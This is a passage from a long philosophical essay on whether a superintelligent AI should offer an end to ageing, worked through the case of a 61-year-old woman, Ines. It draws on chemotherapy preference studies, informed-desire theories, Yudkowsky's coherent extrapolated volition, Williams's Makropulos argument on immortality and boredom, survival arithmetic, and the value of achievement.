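Medicine offers some evidence about what happens when people face a choice they had only imagined. In 1990 a team led by the oncologist Maurice Slevin published a study of how much benefit people would need before they accepted harsh chemotherapy. The researchers approached 106 patients with newly diagnosed solid tumours at a London teaching hospital, and 100 completed the questionnaire. So did 100 matched people without cancer, 148 cancer doctors, 790 general practitioners and 303 cancer nurses. Everyone considered two imaginary treatments, one with severe side effects and one with mild ones. The table gives the median answers for the severe treatment.

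| Smallest benefit that would make the treatment worthwhile | Patients | People without cancer | Doctors and nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a cure | 1% | 50% | 10–50% |
| Extra life | 12 months | 24–60 months | 12–24 months |
| Chance of relief from symptoms | 10% | 75% | 50–75% |

Among the patients, 42.1 per cent would have gone through the severe treatment for three more months of life, compared with 10 per cent of the people without cancer. Half of the patients answered again three months after their treatment had begun, and their answers had not changed significantly. So their willingness did not come just from panic at the diagnosis or ignorance of what chemotherapy is like.

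Slevin's team compared sick people with healthy ones and did not follow anyone from health into illness, so the study doesn't show any one person changing her mind. Still, the matching makes it likely that the illness caused most of the difference. Later studies have mostly found the same. *Patients' perspectives on palliative chemotherapy of colorectal and non-colorectal cancer* reports that patients have generally accepted toxic treatment for smaller gains than healthy people would. *Assessing patients' needs and preferences in the management of advanced colorectal cancer* describes an exception, a 1995 survey in which patients wanted a higher chance of cure than doctors and nurses did. Patients under 40 in that survey would accept a 7 per cent chance, while those who refused chemotherapy were older and usually had no children or had grown-up ones. Ines, at 61 with grown-up children, may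 be more like the people who refused.

Patients' satisfaction with a treatment is a poor guide to whether they chose well. *Treatment decisions in advanced ovarian cancer* mentions a study in which 19 of 25 patients were satisfied with their treatment after three months, although only six were in remission. The satisfied patients may have valued having tried, or they may have made the best of a decision they could no longer undo.

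In a study published in 1984, the psychologist Jay Christensen-Szalanski asked a small group of pregnant women how they weighed avoiding pain against avoiding anaesthesia. He asked them about a month before the birth, several times during labour, and about a month afterwards. Before labour and in its early phase, the women preferred to avoid anaesthesia. During active labour, their preference shifted sharply towards avoiding pain. A month after the birth, they again preferred to avoid anaesthesia for a future birth.

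A month after labour, the women disagreed with what they had wanted during it, even though they had felt the pain. Being in pain at the time therefore doesn't show that they knew best then. Research on hot-cold empathy gaps suggests that they may have been mistaken at both times. People who are calm underestimate how much pain or fear will change what they want, and people in pain or fear overestimate how long they will go on wanting the same thing. A midwife can reasonably give pain relief to a woman who asks for it in labour, whatever she said the month before, because the woman has to bear the pain now and can choose differently next time.

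The comparison with ageing fails in one respect. If Ines refuses treatment at 61, begs for it at 85 and dies without it, nobody can find out whether she would have returned to her first opinion. The answers of healthy people in Slevin's study also suggest that Ines at 61 may be wrong about what she will want when she is dying. An AI should therefore be slow to treat her refusal as binding on her older self, but it also shouldn't treat a plea made in terror as proof that her calm refusal was never sincere. If she could have the treatment at 85 and stop it later, the AI would not need to decide which of the two wishes was her real one.

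### The advice of a better-informed self

Idealised-desire theory seems to offer a way out of the conflict between earlier and later selves. The AI would ask what Ines would want if she knew everything she knows at 61 and everything she knows at 85, so it would not have to choose between the two. Richard Brandt (1979) and Peter Railton (1986) developed well-known versions. In Railton's, a person's good is what she would want her actual self to want if she were fully and vividly informed and made no errors of reasoning. The reference to her actual self matters because a fully informed Ines would already know how to play the cello suites. She would not want lessons herself, but she might well want the actual Ines to have them.

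Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. To compare two lives fairly, the informed self must know what each is like for the person living it, and people can learn some of that only through experience. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, reconstructs the argument on the forum LessWrong in *Against utilitarianism* and considers two ways the informed self might get that experience. It could live the lives one after another and remember them all, or forget each before beginning the next.

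Memory would spoil the comparison that Ines needs. Someone who remembers a thousand healthy years can't find out how it feels to believe she has only twenty left, and Ines says that belief made her ring her brother. Forgetting would solve this problem, but the informed self would still have to decide how much weight to give the verdicts of people with different tastes and concerns, each of whom knew only one life.

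Gwern replies that Sobel requires the informed self never to make mistakes, a standard no moral theory could meet. Among other defenders, Stephen Campbell argues that rough comparisons are good enough, as they are when people compare flavours of ice cream, and Anton Tupa doubts that anyone needs to live a life in order to assess it. A commenter on Gwern's post adds that if well-informed versions of a person disagree about which life to recommend, perhaps neither life is better for her. These replies work well for many choices, since no one needs perfect knowledge to see that Ines was worse off with a slipped disc. They help less with the choice between a mortal life and an ageless one, because the knowledge the informed self needs would change the experience it has to judge.

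Connie Rosati (1995) raised a different problem by asking why Ines should care what this informed self thinks. Norlin (1995), in *Review of Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, calls the informed self an "Ideal Advisor" and reports Rosati's view that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. Someone who knew what every possible life was like might have quite different concerns from Ines, and might be a stranger to her. Rosati also argued that the theory leaves out people's ideals about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu (1997) answers this part of the objection by including those ideals among the motives that the informed self starts with. That would keep the informed Ines closer to the real one, who has firm ideas about growing old well.

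David Enoch (2005) asks why anyone who thinks that desires make things good would want to correct them at all. We check a watch's batteries because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows, and we would have no reason to check them if it did. Similarly, correcting Ines's desires makes sense if they are evidence of something independent of them, such as what is good for her on an objective-list theory, but it is harder to justify if her desires alone determine what is good for her. A desire theorist can reply that Ines herself cares about not acting on false beliefs. Most people surely do, and this justifies correcting the errors she would want corrected, but it doesn't obviously justify replacing her with someone who has lived a thousand lives.

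Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues that versions of the theory based on informed preferences are more plausible than critics suggest. Some philosophers limit the informed self to advice it could justify to the actual person. With that limit, an AI could model a better-informed Ines to work out what to tell her, then let the real Ines decide whether the advice made sense.

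### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposes a superintelligence that applies the idea of informed wishes to the whole of humanity. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his words without helping him, since he would have asked for box B if he had known. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred wants in this deeper sense and "extrapolating" for working it out, which the AI would do in four ways.

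- *If we knew more.* The AI corrects false beliefs, as with Fred's box. Ines might be refusing because she imagines centuries of frailty.
- *If we thought faster.* The AI works out what people would conclude with more time and better reasoning. Ines might notice that her argument for a limit doesn't favour 80 over 150.
- *If we were more the people we wished we were.* Yudkowsky imagines that Fred wants to kill a man he hates, but also hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The AI would leave the killing out of Fred's volition. Ines might wish that she were braver about change, or more at peace with growing old.
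- *If we had grown up farther together.* People form their values in company, so the AI models how they would influence one another over time instead of extrapolating each of them alone.

The AI would then act where the results agreed. Yudkowsky has three measures of how far it can trust those results. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when a slightly different conversation would lead Ines to a different conclusion. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when she would resent having the treatment but also resent going without it. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to her now. At a short distance, she would readily agree once someone explained it. At a medium distance, she would need a long education before it seemed obvious, and at a long distance, she would find it incomprehensible.

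Yudkowsky thinks that only short distances are safe between humans, because we are bad at predicting one another and too fond of interfering for other people's good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his decision stands. Yudkowsky does not simply extend this rule to machines, because he thinks a genie who warned Fred about a deadly wish, and granted it when Fred refused to listen, would be little better than a murderer. The example is not much help with Ines, because the AI would be leaving her to a process that started before the AI existed, rather than killing her or granting a wish she had misunderstood.

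To protect people from an AI that extrapolated too boldly, Yudkowsky proposed that it should generally need much less agreement to prevent something than to push humanity towards one particular future. He imagines that our distant future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. The AI should not then fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop us from destroying all of it.

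This rule counts strongly against ending ageing in everyone, which would push all of humanity into one future. It is less clear whether the rule counts against only offering the treatment. An offer leaves more futures open, but a determined minority might still object, and an AI that readily deferred to them would leave everyone else to age. The rule also depends on what counts as preventing something. If ending ageing could be described as preventing deaths, the AI would need less agreement to go ahead. Yudkowsky's distinction works best when people agree on what happens if the AI does nothing and are content with it, and neither is true of ageing.

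Yudkowsky demoted the rule later in the same paper. He had come to see the proposal as a way for humanity to choose a system, rather than as the system people would live under. If the first version required too much agreement, people might never be able to replace it with something better. He therefore moved the rules about agreement and influence to a list of features that humanity might adopt later, and said the first version should include them only if they did not get in the way. A designer who wanted to protect people like Ines from a confident majority could not rely on the rule and would need a separate safeguard. Yudkowsky would object that this gives the designer's opinion too much weight.

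Yudkowsky suggests in the paper that an AI might set a few simple background rules for the world, which would work like laws of nature, and leave people to run their lives within them. He gives ageing as an example of a rule we already live under. People grow old, weaken and die, which he calls "the diametric opposite of what I would prefer". He says his preference carries no extra weight, because he thinks the programmers deserve no larger vote than anybody else. The extrapolation would have to determine whether humanity would reverse the rule.

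### Whether a love of finitude would survive

The result would probably depend on why someone values finitude. Some people believe nobody would get anything done without a deadline. Fight Aging! replies that people who can expect to live to 80 are no lazier than Romans who could expect to live into their forties, and that opportunities disappear whether or not anyone dies. An AI that knew more could find out whether this holds for much longer lives. If it does, people who valued death only as a deadline would no longer have a reason to want it. Ines might realise that she had children when she did partly because she was in love, and that her brother could have been hit by a bus at any time.

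Other people may be rationalising what they can't avoid. Thinking faster would help them see this, but seeing it might not change their minds. People who learn that they love their home town because they grew up there usually go on loving it.

A third kind of person prefers a life with an end, as someone might prefer a short novel to a long one. No fact contradicts this preference, and more thought may only make it clearer. Considering what she would want as the person she wishes she were might strengthen it, if she admires people who grow old gracefully and hopes to become one. But if an end is all she wants, learning that an ageless life would also have one could change what she asks for.

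Growing up farther together is the hardest part to predict, and it may favour long life from the start. To find out what Ines would think after three hundred years of learning and conversation, the AI has to model someone who has already had the long life that the real Ines is deciding whether to have, and who has probably got used to it. The AI could instead model an Ines who grows old and dies at 85, but that would leave out most of the growing up. A designer could reduce the problem by extrapolating only far enough to correct Ines's mistakes, without giving her another lifetime. Yudkowsky's own measure supports this, because the opinions of a 300-year-old are likely to be a long way from anything she would now recognise.

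The extrapolation might also give different answers for different people. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the idea that human values would converge on reflection a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He borrows the writer Scott Alexander's argument that moral views which agree about familiar cases can diverge wildly about unfamiliar ones. A hedonist, a Catholic and someone who values the shape of a whole life can all agree that it is sad when a healthy person dies at 20, but disagree completely about a healthy person who wants to die at 800. Familiar cases therefore give an AI little evidence about which of these views, if any, a wiser humanity would favour.

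### If people still disagree

People on both sides might at first accept extrapolation as a fair procedure. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later explanation of the proposal, compares them to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron but agree on how to measure it. Someone who loves finitude and someone who hates ageing could each expect a wiser humanity to agree with them. The same article notes that agreeing on the method is easier before the result is known. One of them will be disappointed, and may then doubt the method.

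Where people's extrapolated wishes differ, the AI is supposed not to intervene. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want an AI to protect them from being killed, but people would still want different pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent the killing and let them choose their own pizza. Yudkowsky similarly wants the AI to keep options open when it can't predict what people will decide.

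If a superintelligence left ageing alone, however, people would have no choice about it. They can choose pizza toppings without its help, but they can't stop ageing without it, so an AI that did nothing because people disagreed would in effect side with those who wanted everyone to stay mortal. To leave the choice to individuals, as with pizza toppings, it would have to make the treatment available and let each person take or refuse it. People would still have to agree on who should decide, but not on whether death is good. The surveys suggest they may agree that individuals should decide, since many people who would refuse life-extending treatments would still let others have them.

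However, the surveys recorded only stated wishes, and a minority might object so strongly that the AI had to take notice. Yudkowsky says that under his proposal, a strong and clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60 per cent. This could protect a small group that wanted to go on ageing, but it could also help a small group that wanted everyone else to go on ageing. In a note added to the Arbital article in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts a related warning from Thomas Cederborg. Under one scheme for bargaining between different views, 1 per cent of people could take control of the whole future if they sincerely wanted to make everyone else suffer, because the others would give up almost anything to prevent it. So an AI that counted strength of feeling would also need to take into account whose life each feeling was about.

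Ines's wish is easier to respect because it is about her own life. The AI could tell her what it thinks she has misunderstood, including that she could age more slowly instead of not at all, and that many people feel differently when they are ill. It could also tell her that she would probably accept the treatment if she had already lived for three centuries, and explain why it doesn't put much trust in that prediction. If she still says no, there is no better-informed version of her for the AI to follow instead, because she already knows everything relevant to her choice that the AI knows.

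## Whether endless life would be good for the person living it

The AI can't tell Ines what it is like to live for a thousand years, because nobody has done it. Philosophers have tried to work out from ordinary lives whether such a life could be good. Most of them start from Bernard Williams's essay "The Makropulos Case" (1973), which concludes that anyone who lived long enough would have no reason to go on.

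### Elina Makropulos at 342

Williams took his example from a play by Karel Čapek that Leoš Janáček made into an opera. A sixteenth-century court physician tests an elixir of life on his daughter, Elina Makropulos. It keeps her at 42 (37 in some versions) for three hundred years. At 342 she is a celebrated singer who takes no joy in anything. "In the end it is the same," she says, "singing and silence." She refuses another dose and dies, and a young woman destroys the formula while some older men protest.

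Williams thought Elina was bored because everything that could happen to a woman of her character, and make sense to her, had already happened. To explain why this left her with nothing to live for, he argued that death is normally bad because it stops people getting most of what they want, and anyone who wants something has a reason to resist whatever would stop her getting it.

Some desires, however, give no one a reason to live. Ines wants a warm house next winter if she is going to be alive, but she doesn't stay alive in order to be warm. Williams called such desires conditional. A *categorical desire* gives a person a reason to go on living. Williams imagined someone who considers suicide and decides against it because there is something she still wants. She can't want it only on condition that she will be alive, since that is what she is deciding. Ines has categorical desires to master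 the cello suites and to see what becomes of her children. Neither has to be enough by itself to keep her going, because most people have several. But Williams doubted that a wish to stay alive would be enough for someone who wanted nothing else.

Death is therefore a misfortune for anyone who still has categorical desires, whether she is 30 or 300. Williams argued that in a long enough life these desires would run out. Pereira and Timmerman (2020) reconstruct his argument in detail in *The (un)desirability of immortality*. A shorter version follows.

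1. Given enough time, a person will either satisfy or lose interest in every categorical desire she now has.
2. She will then either be bored with everything or have acquired new categorical desires.
3. If she is bored with everything, she will have no reason to go on living.
4. If all her categorical desires are new, her life will be so far from anything she cares about now that she has no reason now to hope for it.
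5. She therefore has no reason now to want to live beyond that point.

If Williams is right, Ines could either stay the same and get bored, or change and lose touch with who she was when she took the treatment. He thought anyone with a human character would face this dilemma, so a livelier woman than Elina would only have taken longer to reach the same state.

None of the steps in Williams's argument refers to living forever. In an IEET article, Danaher reports Scheffler's complaint that the argument applies just as much to a very long life as to an endless one. Greene's *Value in Very Long Lives* (2017) also discusses it as an argument against living significantly longer. So an AI couldn't dismiss the argument by pointing out that an ageless life would end eventually.

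### Whether desires run out

Fischer argues against the claim that every categorical desire eventually fades. He distinguishes self-exhausting pleasures, which people want only once or a few times, from repeatable ones. Someone who has climbed Everest may feel no need to climb it again. Someone who loves a song will get sick of it if she plays it all day, but not if she leaves enough time between hearings. Ines's winter swims are a repeatable pleasure, like the song, because she doesn't swim just to find out what it feels like.

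Mitchell-Yellin and Fischer (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, add projects that nobody could finish. If a reader sets out to read every good novel, people will have written more by the time she finishes her list. Other philosophers have suggested pursuing truth, pursuing justice, and becoming a better person.

Shelly Kagan had already argued that new things can stop feeling new. He imagines someone who has seen billions of great works of art. The next painting will be one she has never seen, but it won't engage her afresh. Pereira and Timmerman doubt that any principle could determine how many paintings someone must see before another is worthless. They also report the reply that it would be absurd to treat close relationships this way. Kagan's point seems much weaker for people than for paintings. Ines loves her brother as a particular person, and having had several other brothers wouldn't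 use up what he offers her.

Gorman objects to Fischer on different grounds in *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited*, arguing that boredom is a response to a lack of interest, which more pleasure need not cure. A person stays interested in something only while it has aspects that she cares about and can still do something with, for instance by working them out or judging them. A film may be as good on the hundredth viewing as on the first, but by then the viewer has nothing left to work out or judge.

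People can also be bored in different ways. After seven hours, a mathematician may be sick of equations but want to go back to them the next day. A coin collector may lose interest in coins for good and take up something else. Everything can seem pointless on a wet Sunday, and the feeling can be gone by Monday. Gorman thinks Elina's boredom is worse than any of these because she feels, correctly, that nothing will ever hold her interest again. In 2009, Lisa Bortolotti and Yujin Nagasawa drew a related distinction between boredom with a particular situation and habitual boredom. Some people are habitually bored at 25, when they have had little time to repeat anything. Bortolotti and Nagasawa argued that Williams had given no persuasive reason to think an immortal life must be boring.

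Gorman does defend Williams against the reply that the world is full of new things to do. Each person may be able to take a genuine interest in only some of them. If Ines learned to play golf because an AI advised her that she needed a hobby for the next century, golf would interest her only as a means to something else, the way finding her seat interests an airline passenger. A pursuit that gives her a reason to live has to grow out of what she already cares about, and Gorman thinks a person could run out of such pursuits.

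Still, Gorman doesn't think everyone would end up like Elina. Someone who wants to paint her best painting yet can satisfy that desire and have it again the next morning. Someone who wants to do one good deed a day will find that people keep needing different things, though she might have to look harder if a superintelligence had met most of their needs. On the other hand, inventing slightly different trumpets to have something new to master would probably become tedious. Gorman concludes that the outcome depends on a person's character, so Williams was wrong to say that everyone must end up like Elina.

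Forgetting might help too. Christopher Belshaw points out that someone is bored by *Hamlet* the twentieth time partly because she remembers the other nineteen. After a break of a thousand years, Ines might come back to the cello as a beginner. Roy Perrett finds this prospect nauseating, because a person who keeps losing her progress never gets anywhere. Gorman adds that even someone who had forgotten would eventually realise that she had probably done it all before. Some people would find that thought unbearable and others wouldn't mind, so the answer again depends on character, and Gorman warns that nobody can know in advance which sort of person she is. An AI with a very good model of Ines might make a better guess, but it couldn't check that guess against records of people who had lived for centuries, because there would be none.

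Thaddeus Metz questions whether being bored would leave someone with no reason to live. He argues that Mother Teresa's life would have had meaning even if every minute of her work had bored her, because she helped so many people. He may be right about meaning, but hardly anyone would take the treatment in order to spend centuries doing worthwhile work that bored them. Nobody would need to make that sacrifice either, because a superintelligence could do the dull work.

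### Whether she would still be Ines

Many people avoid boredom by taking up new things, and Williams thought that over a long enough time this would leave them with lives they could not look forward to now. Pereira and Timmerman defend this idea with a case from Jeff McMahan. A twenty-year-old has an illness that will kill her within five years. A cure would give her about sixty more happy years, but it would also change her personality completely. She would hate the sports she now likes, lose touch with her closest friends and make plans that seem bizarre to her today. Pereira and Timmerman expect most people to hesitate or refuse, even though refusing would mean living about 55 fewer years.

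The cure works all at once, whereas an ageless person would change gradually. Sophie-Grace Chappell compares a person's projects to the threads in a rope, which are short but overlap. On this view, Ines at 61 has reason to care about herself at 1,000 because one set of projects leads into another. Marya Schechtman replies that people can lose their identity slowly as well as quickly. Someone might move by small steps into a political extremism that would horrify her now, and knowing that the change would be slow would not comfort her.

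David Benatar objects that the argument would also count against wanting an ordinary mortal life. Small children don't have the desires they will have as adults, and many would find their future lives dull or incomprehensible. If that gave them no reason to want those lives, a six-year-old would have no reason to want to reach forty. One could reply that the demand applies only to immortal lives, but Pereira and Timmerman reject this reply because it gives no reason to treat mortal and immortal lives differently.

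Benatar's example is convincing about interests but less so about values, because a six-year-old has few settled values to lose. Derek Parfit imagined a generous young Russian nobleman who expects to become greedy as he gets older. It makes sense for him to worry about this, even if the greedy old man would be perfectly happy. Ines might not care whether she still plays the cello at 400, but she might care very much whether she is still kind.

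### Values and a changing world

Mitchell-Yellin argues in *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality* that Williams should have based his account on values instead of desires. If Elina has lost all her categorical desires, she seems to fail Williams's own test for being the same woman who took the elixir, since he ties a person's identity to such desires. If she still has them but feels detached from them, then having a desire isn't enough to give someone a reason to live. Mitchell-Yellin thinks people's values explain why they identify with some of their desires and feel detached from others.

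In his account, to value something is to be disposed to think it good, to have feelings about how it is doing, to see reasons for those feelings, and to want to protect or promote it. He supports the emphasis on values with studies by Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols, who asked people to imagine meeting an acquaintance after forty years. Participants were more likely to say the acquaintance had become a different person if her moral traits had changed than if her memory, personality or preferences had.

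The difference between wanting and valuing matters for boredom because getting what one wants should end the wanting but need not end the valuing. Someone who wants a watch has no reason to go on wanting to get it once she has bought it. If she values the watch, she keeps looking after it and minds when it gets scratched. Protecting something has no natural end. Mitchell-Yellin mentions a woman in her eighties, married since she was eighteen, who lies beside her dying husband and worries that he may be in pain. The repetition in their long marriage hasn't made her tired of him.

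Cheshire Calhoun argues that people may lose the ability to engage with things they still consider valuable. Mitchell-Yellin replies that they may only be tired or distracted. A busy father may ignore a scratch on his watch, then dig frantically through the recycling when he thinks he has thrown it out. But Mitchell-Yellin admits that people who care about something for sixty years may not be able to do so for six thousand. His examples show that familiarity alone doesn't destroy love within an ordinary lifetime, and that is enough to make Williams's claim about everyone seem too strong.

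Mitchell-Yellin thinks the greater danger is that the world will lose the things people live for. People can set out to make something that doesn't exist yet, but they can't protect something that has gone. Over thousands of years Ines would lose friends, landscapes, careers and kinds of music, and with them some of her reasons to live. An aligned superintelligence could do more about this than about boredom. It could offer the treatment to her brother too, keep the sea clean enough to swim in, and preserve recordings and instruments. It couldn't keep everything as she likes it without stopping other people from changing things. It also couldn't make her brother accept the treatment, so she might want to know his decision before she made her own.

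### How long an ageless life would last

A designer who took Williams seriously would want to know how many people would live long enough to face his problem. Suppose everyone has the same chance *h* of dying each year. The chance of surviving *n* years is then (1 − *h*)ⁿ, and the average remaining lifetime is about 1/*h* years. With a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, slightly higher than the one Bostrom used, the average is about 1,000 years, but the median is only about 693 because a minority of very long lives pulls up the average.

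| Yearly risk of death | Mean years left | Median years left | Chance of 1,000 more years | Chance of 10,000 more years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 693 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 6,930 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 100,000 | 69,300 | 99% | 90% |
| None (indestructible) | No limit | No limit | 100% | 100% |

At an annual risk of death of 0.1 per cent, about 74 per cent of people would live for another 300 years, as long as Elina spent on the elixir. Most ageless people would therefore find out whether Williams was right about people like them. But only about one in 22,000 would live for another 10,000 years, so arguments about an infinite life apply to hardly anyone. Aaron Smuts, for example, worries that immortals could take no pride in their achievements. He argues that anyone with infinite time could write Shakespeare's plays by persistence alone, but nobody is likely to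 do that by accident in 10,000 years.

A superintelligence would probably also reduce the risk of accidental death. If that risk started at 0.1 per cent a year and halved every century, an ageless person would have about an 82 per cent chance of never dying by accident, because the risk from all future centuries combined would be no more than that of two centuries at the original rate. This ignores physical limits, such as the eventual fate of the stars. A designer who meant to give people long lives with a natural end might therefore give most of them lives that ended only if they chose.

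Whether they could choose to die would then matter a great deal. Suppose that in each century Ines had a 1 per cent chance of falling permanently into Elina's kind of boredom. If she were indestructible, she would almost certainly fall into it eventually, and it would last forever. If instead she did not age but had a constant 0.1 per cent chance each year of dying in an accident, she would have about a one in eleven chance of becoming bored in this way before she died that way. If she did, she could end her life.

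### Whether choices need a deadline

Williams worried that people would run out of things to care about. Others worry that people with endless time would still care about things but put them off forever, or would care less deeply. In 1994 Martha Nussbaum argued that people could not raise children, love each other or do demanding work with the same intensity without knowing that their time was limited. Leon Kass suggested in 2001 that people take life seriously because it is short. He also thought mortality made some virtues possible, since only someone who can die can risk her life for others.

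Todd May wanted to be both a novelist and a philosopher, but he had to choose. An immortal could be one and then the other. May concedes that immortality would spare people the terrible regret of wondering what they might have become. But he thinks it would also make their relationships less serious, because they would have less to sacrifice for a friend and could always find another one later.

Scheffler argues that people decide what matters by relying on the stages of a life, and against a background of illness, danger and loss. Creatures exempt from all three might not value anything the way we do, so it may make no sense to wish for an endless version of our own lives. Someone could coherently wish to live differently and learn to value different things, but people who want more time for the life they already have would not get it that way.

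The objection is strongest against an indestructible life. If Ines and her brother could never die, she would always have time to apologise to him. If they were ageless but could still be killed, she might leave it too late. With a yearly risk of death of 0.1 per cent each, there would be about a 10 per cent chance that at least one of them died within fifty years. An ageless person could also risk her life for a stranger, and she would stand to lose far more than someone who ages, so if Kass's point about courage supports either side, it supports agelessness.

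Things other than death would still impose deadlines. Mitchell-Yellin and Fischer point out that a father who wants to see his child walk for the first time can't put it off, even if both will live forever, and that having plenty of time doesn't console someone in agony. Most deadlines people work to are much shorter than a lifetime. If Ines practises hard this week, it is probably because she has a concert on Friday.

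The argument about deadlines is still partly right. An ageless life can end at any time, but because the risk never rises, Ines would never feel that her time was running out. If she put off ringing her brother for a year, the chance that either of them would die before she called would be only about 1 in 500. She is probably right that she made peace with him partly because they were both getting old, and some people in her position would keep putting it off. That would be a real loss, though they would also be spared the grief of having started too late.

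But this is a reason to have some limit, and the limit could be 300 years as easily as 80. Someone defending 80 would have to show that the extra urgency was worth more than another 220 years of life. Pereira and Timmerman note that Nussbaum herself had given up her strict opposition to immortality by 2013, in an essay subtitled "Incomplete Arguments and False Consolations".

### Being able to stop

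Even if Williams is right that endless life would eventually become tedious for everyone, that is a reason for people to be able to stop living when it does, and it doesn't justify making them die at 80. Elina had a good reason to refuse the elixir at 342. She would have had no such reason at 80 if there were still things she wanted to live for, and by Williams's own account her death would then have been a misfortune. Making her die at 80 to save her from boredom at 342 would have deprived her of all the good years in between.

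The *Mahabharata*, the ancient Indian epic, describes something close to this. The warrior Bhishma has been granted the power to die only when he wishes. After an enemy fills him with arrows, he lies on the battlefield and teaches until he is ready to die. The poem presents this power as a blessing, but if he had been unable to die, lying on the arrows would have been torture. Like Bhishma, Ines wouldn't have to keep living, though she would have less control than he does because an accident could still kill her.

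The ability to stop also changes how risky a long life is. Gorman compares taking an elixir of immortality with refusing it. Taking it has infinite value if the person stays interested forever and infinitely negative value if she becomes permanently bored, while a good mortal life has finite value. Decision theory handles infinite values badly, and Gorman advises great caution. Pereira and Timmerman reply that refusing is just as risky, since a person who refuses may miss an infinite good.

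Neither infinity applies to Ines if she can leave. We can count each year she is engaged as 1 and each year she is bored as −1. If she ages normally and dies at 85, she has 24 good years left. If she takes the treatment and is bored from the age of 342, she has 281 good years first. Leaving accidents aside, the treatment would make her worse off only if she then spent more than 257 years bored. The calculation is crude, and someone who cares about the shape of her life won't accept that its value is a sum of good years. But it does answer the worry that Ines might be risking an eternity of boredom.

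Some philosophers doubt that the extra years would be worth much even without boredom. In *Longevity*, MacLean (2024) argues that living longer won't add value to the lives of most people who reach a reasonable age, and concludes that countries such as Britain and the United States shouldn't spend health-care resources on extending the normal lifespan. He may be right about the spending, but a superintelligence could make the treatment cost very little. Even if he is right about most people, his claim gives an AI no reason to refuse treatment to the rest, and those who found that living longer added no value to their lives could stop treatment.

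Being able to stop does not solve every problem. If Ines slowly turned into someone she would now despise, that later woman would be content and would not want to stop. Ines could reasonably refuse a long life for this reason, although the same change could happen by the time she is 85.

People might also stop at the wrong time. Boredom that will pass in a few days can feel exactly like boredom that will never pass, so a person who ended her life because of it might lose centuries she would have enjoyed. Elina only had to refuse another dose to die, which might be easier than what most ageless people would have to do. If the treatment lasted indefinitely, a person tired of life would have to do something to end her life, and she might live on for years because she couldn't bring herself to do it. She would be better off if she could stop the treatment and start ageing again, because she would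 then have decades to change her mind.

### When the option is a burden

In *Against the Right to Die* (1992), the philosopher J. David Velleman claims that an option can harm someone who is free to ignore it. He argues that giving some dying patients a right to euthanasia would harm them even if they chose wisely whether to use it.

He reasons that a new option takes away an old one. Once a neighbour invites Ines to dinner, she can no longer stay at home without turning the neighbour down. In the same way, once a patient has a right to euthanasia, other people may regard her as alive by choice and ask her to justify that choice. If her care is expensive or exhausting for her family, she might feel she owes them an explanation for every day she lives. *‘Alive by default’* (2019) describes the loss similarly: patients can no longer stay alive by default, and must justify their existence to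 others if they want to seem reasonable.

An ageless person who could die whenever she liked would be in this position for centuries. At 400, Ines could no longer say that her time hadn't come. Her descendants might wonder aloud why she was still living in the house on the headland. Even if no one pressured her, she might grow tired of having to decide every year whether her life was worth continuing.

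The burden would probably be lighter for Ines than for Velleman's patients. They are ill and depend on other people, who make real sacrifices to keep them alive. Ines would be healthy, and in a world of plenty she would need little from her family. If nearly everyone were ageless, being alive at 400 would seem too ordinary to need explaining. But these are predictions about how people would behave, and the pressure could still be severe for someone whose relatives wanted her gone.

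Taking away the option to die would relieve Ines of the burden of justifying being alive, but it would do far more harm than good because it would leave her with an indestructible life. Making everyone die at 80 would also spare people from having to justify being alive at 400, but only because nobody would live that long. Velleman suggests a less drastic approach, in which doctors might be permitted to carry out voluntary euthanasia without patients having a right to receive it. An AI could similarly help a person who came to it with a lasting wish to die, but never raise the subject with anyone else.

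The AI couldn't be so discreet about ending ageing, because people can't ask for a treatment they have never heard of. Once Ines knows the treatment exists, her children can ask her why she is choosing to die, and "everyone does" will no longer be an answer. She may find this harder to bear than ageing itself. Keeping the treatment secret would spare her the question, but people who desperately wanted to live would die without learning they could have been saved.

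## Which difficulties are worth keeping

Ines might stop ageing, stay interested in life for centuries and still find that the AI had left her little to do. It could grow her food, heal her injuries and, while she slept, give her the skill to play the cello suites. Many people would say she had lost something, though they might disagree about what.

Some difficulties are worth having only for what they bring. After her slipped disc, Ines did months of dull exercises so that she could walk without pain, and she would happily have taken a pill instead. To test whether a difficulty is of this kind, we can imagine the AI supplying all its results without it and ask whether anything worth having would be missing. Nothing would be missing if a pill had healed Ines's back. But if the AI made her able to play the suites without practice, she would not have learned them herself. Whether that matters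 depends largely on how valuable achievement is.

### Why achievements have to be difficult

Objective-list theorists often include achievement among the things that are good for people, but it is a fairly recent addition. Von Kriegstein (2016) notes in *Review of Gwen Bradford* that Roderick Chisholm's 1968 summary of Western thinking about intrinsic value included pleasure, love, beauty and proportion but not achievement.

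Gwen Bradford's book *Achievement* (2015) gives the most developed account of what was missing. As Bradford (2016) summarises in *Featured Philosop-her*, an achievement is a process that leads to a product, and the process must be both difficult and competent. Climbing Everest is an achievement, but reaching the summit by helicopter isn't. Tying a shoelace is an achievement for a man with one arm. The competence requirement excludes people who struggle without knowing what they are doing and succeed by accident, but it allows some luck, as in the discovery of penicillin.

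By this standard, AI can already produce results that are hardly anyone's achievement. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) describes a friend who set a world record for the fastest computer-assisted run through the game Pokémon Blue. The friend, who had never run the game before, spent a couple of days prompting Anthropic's Claude to do it and did little that was difficult.

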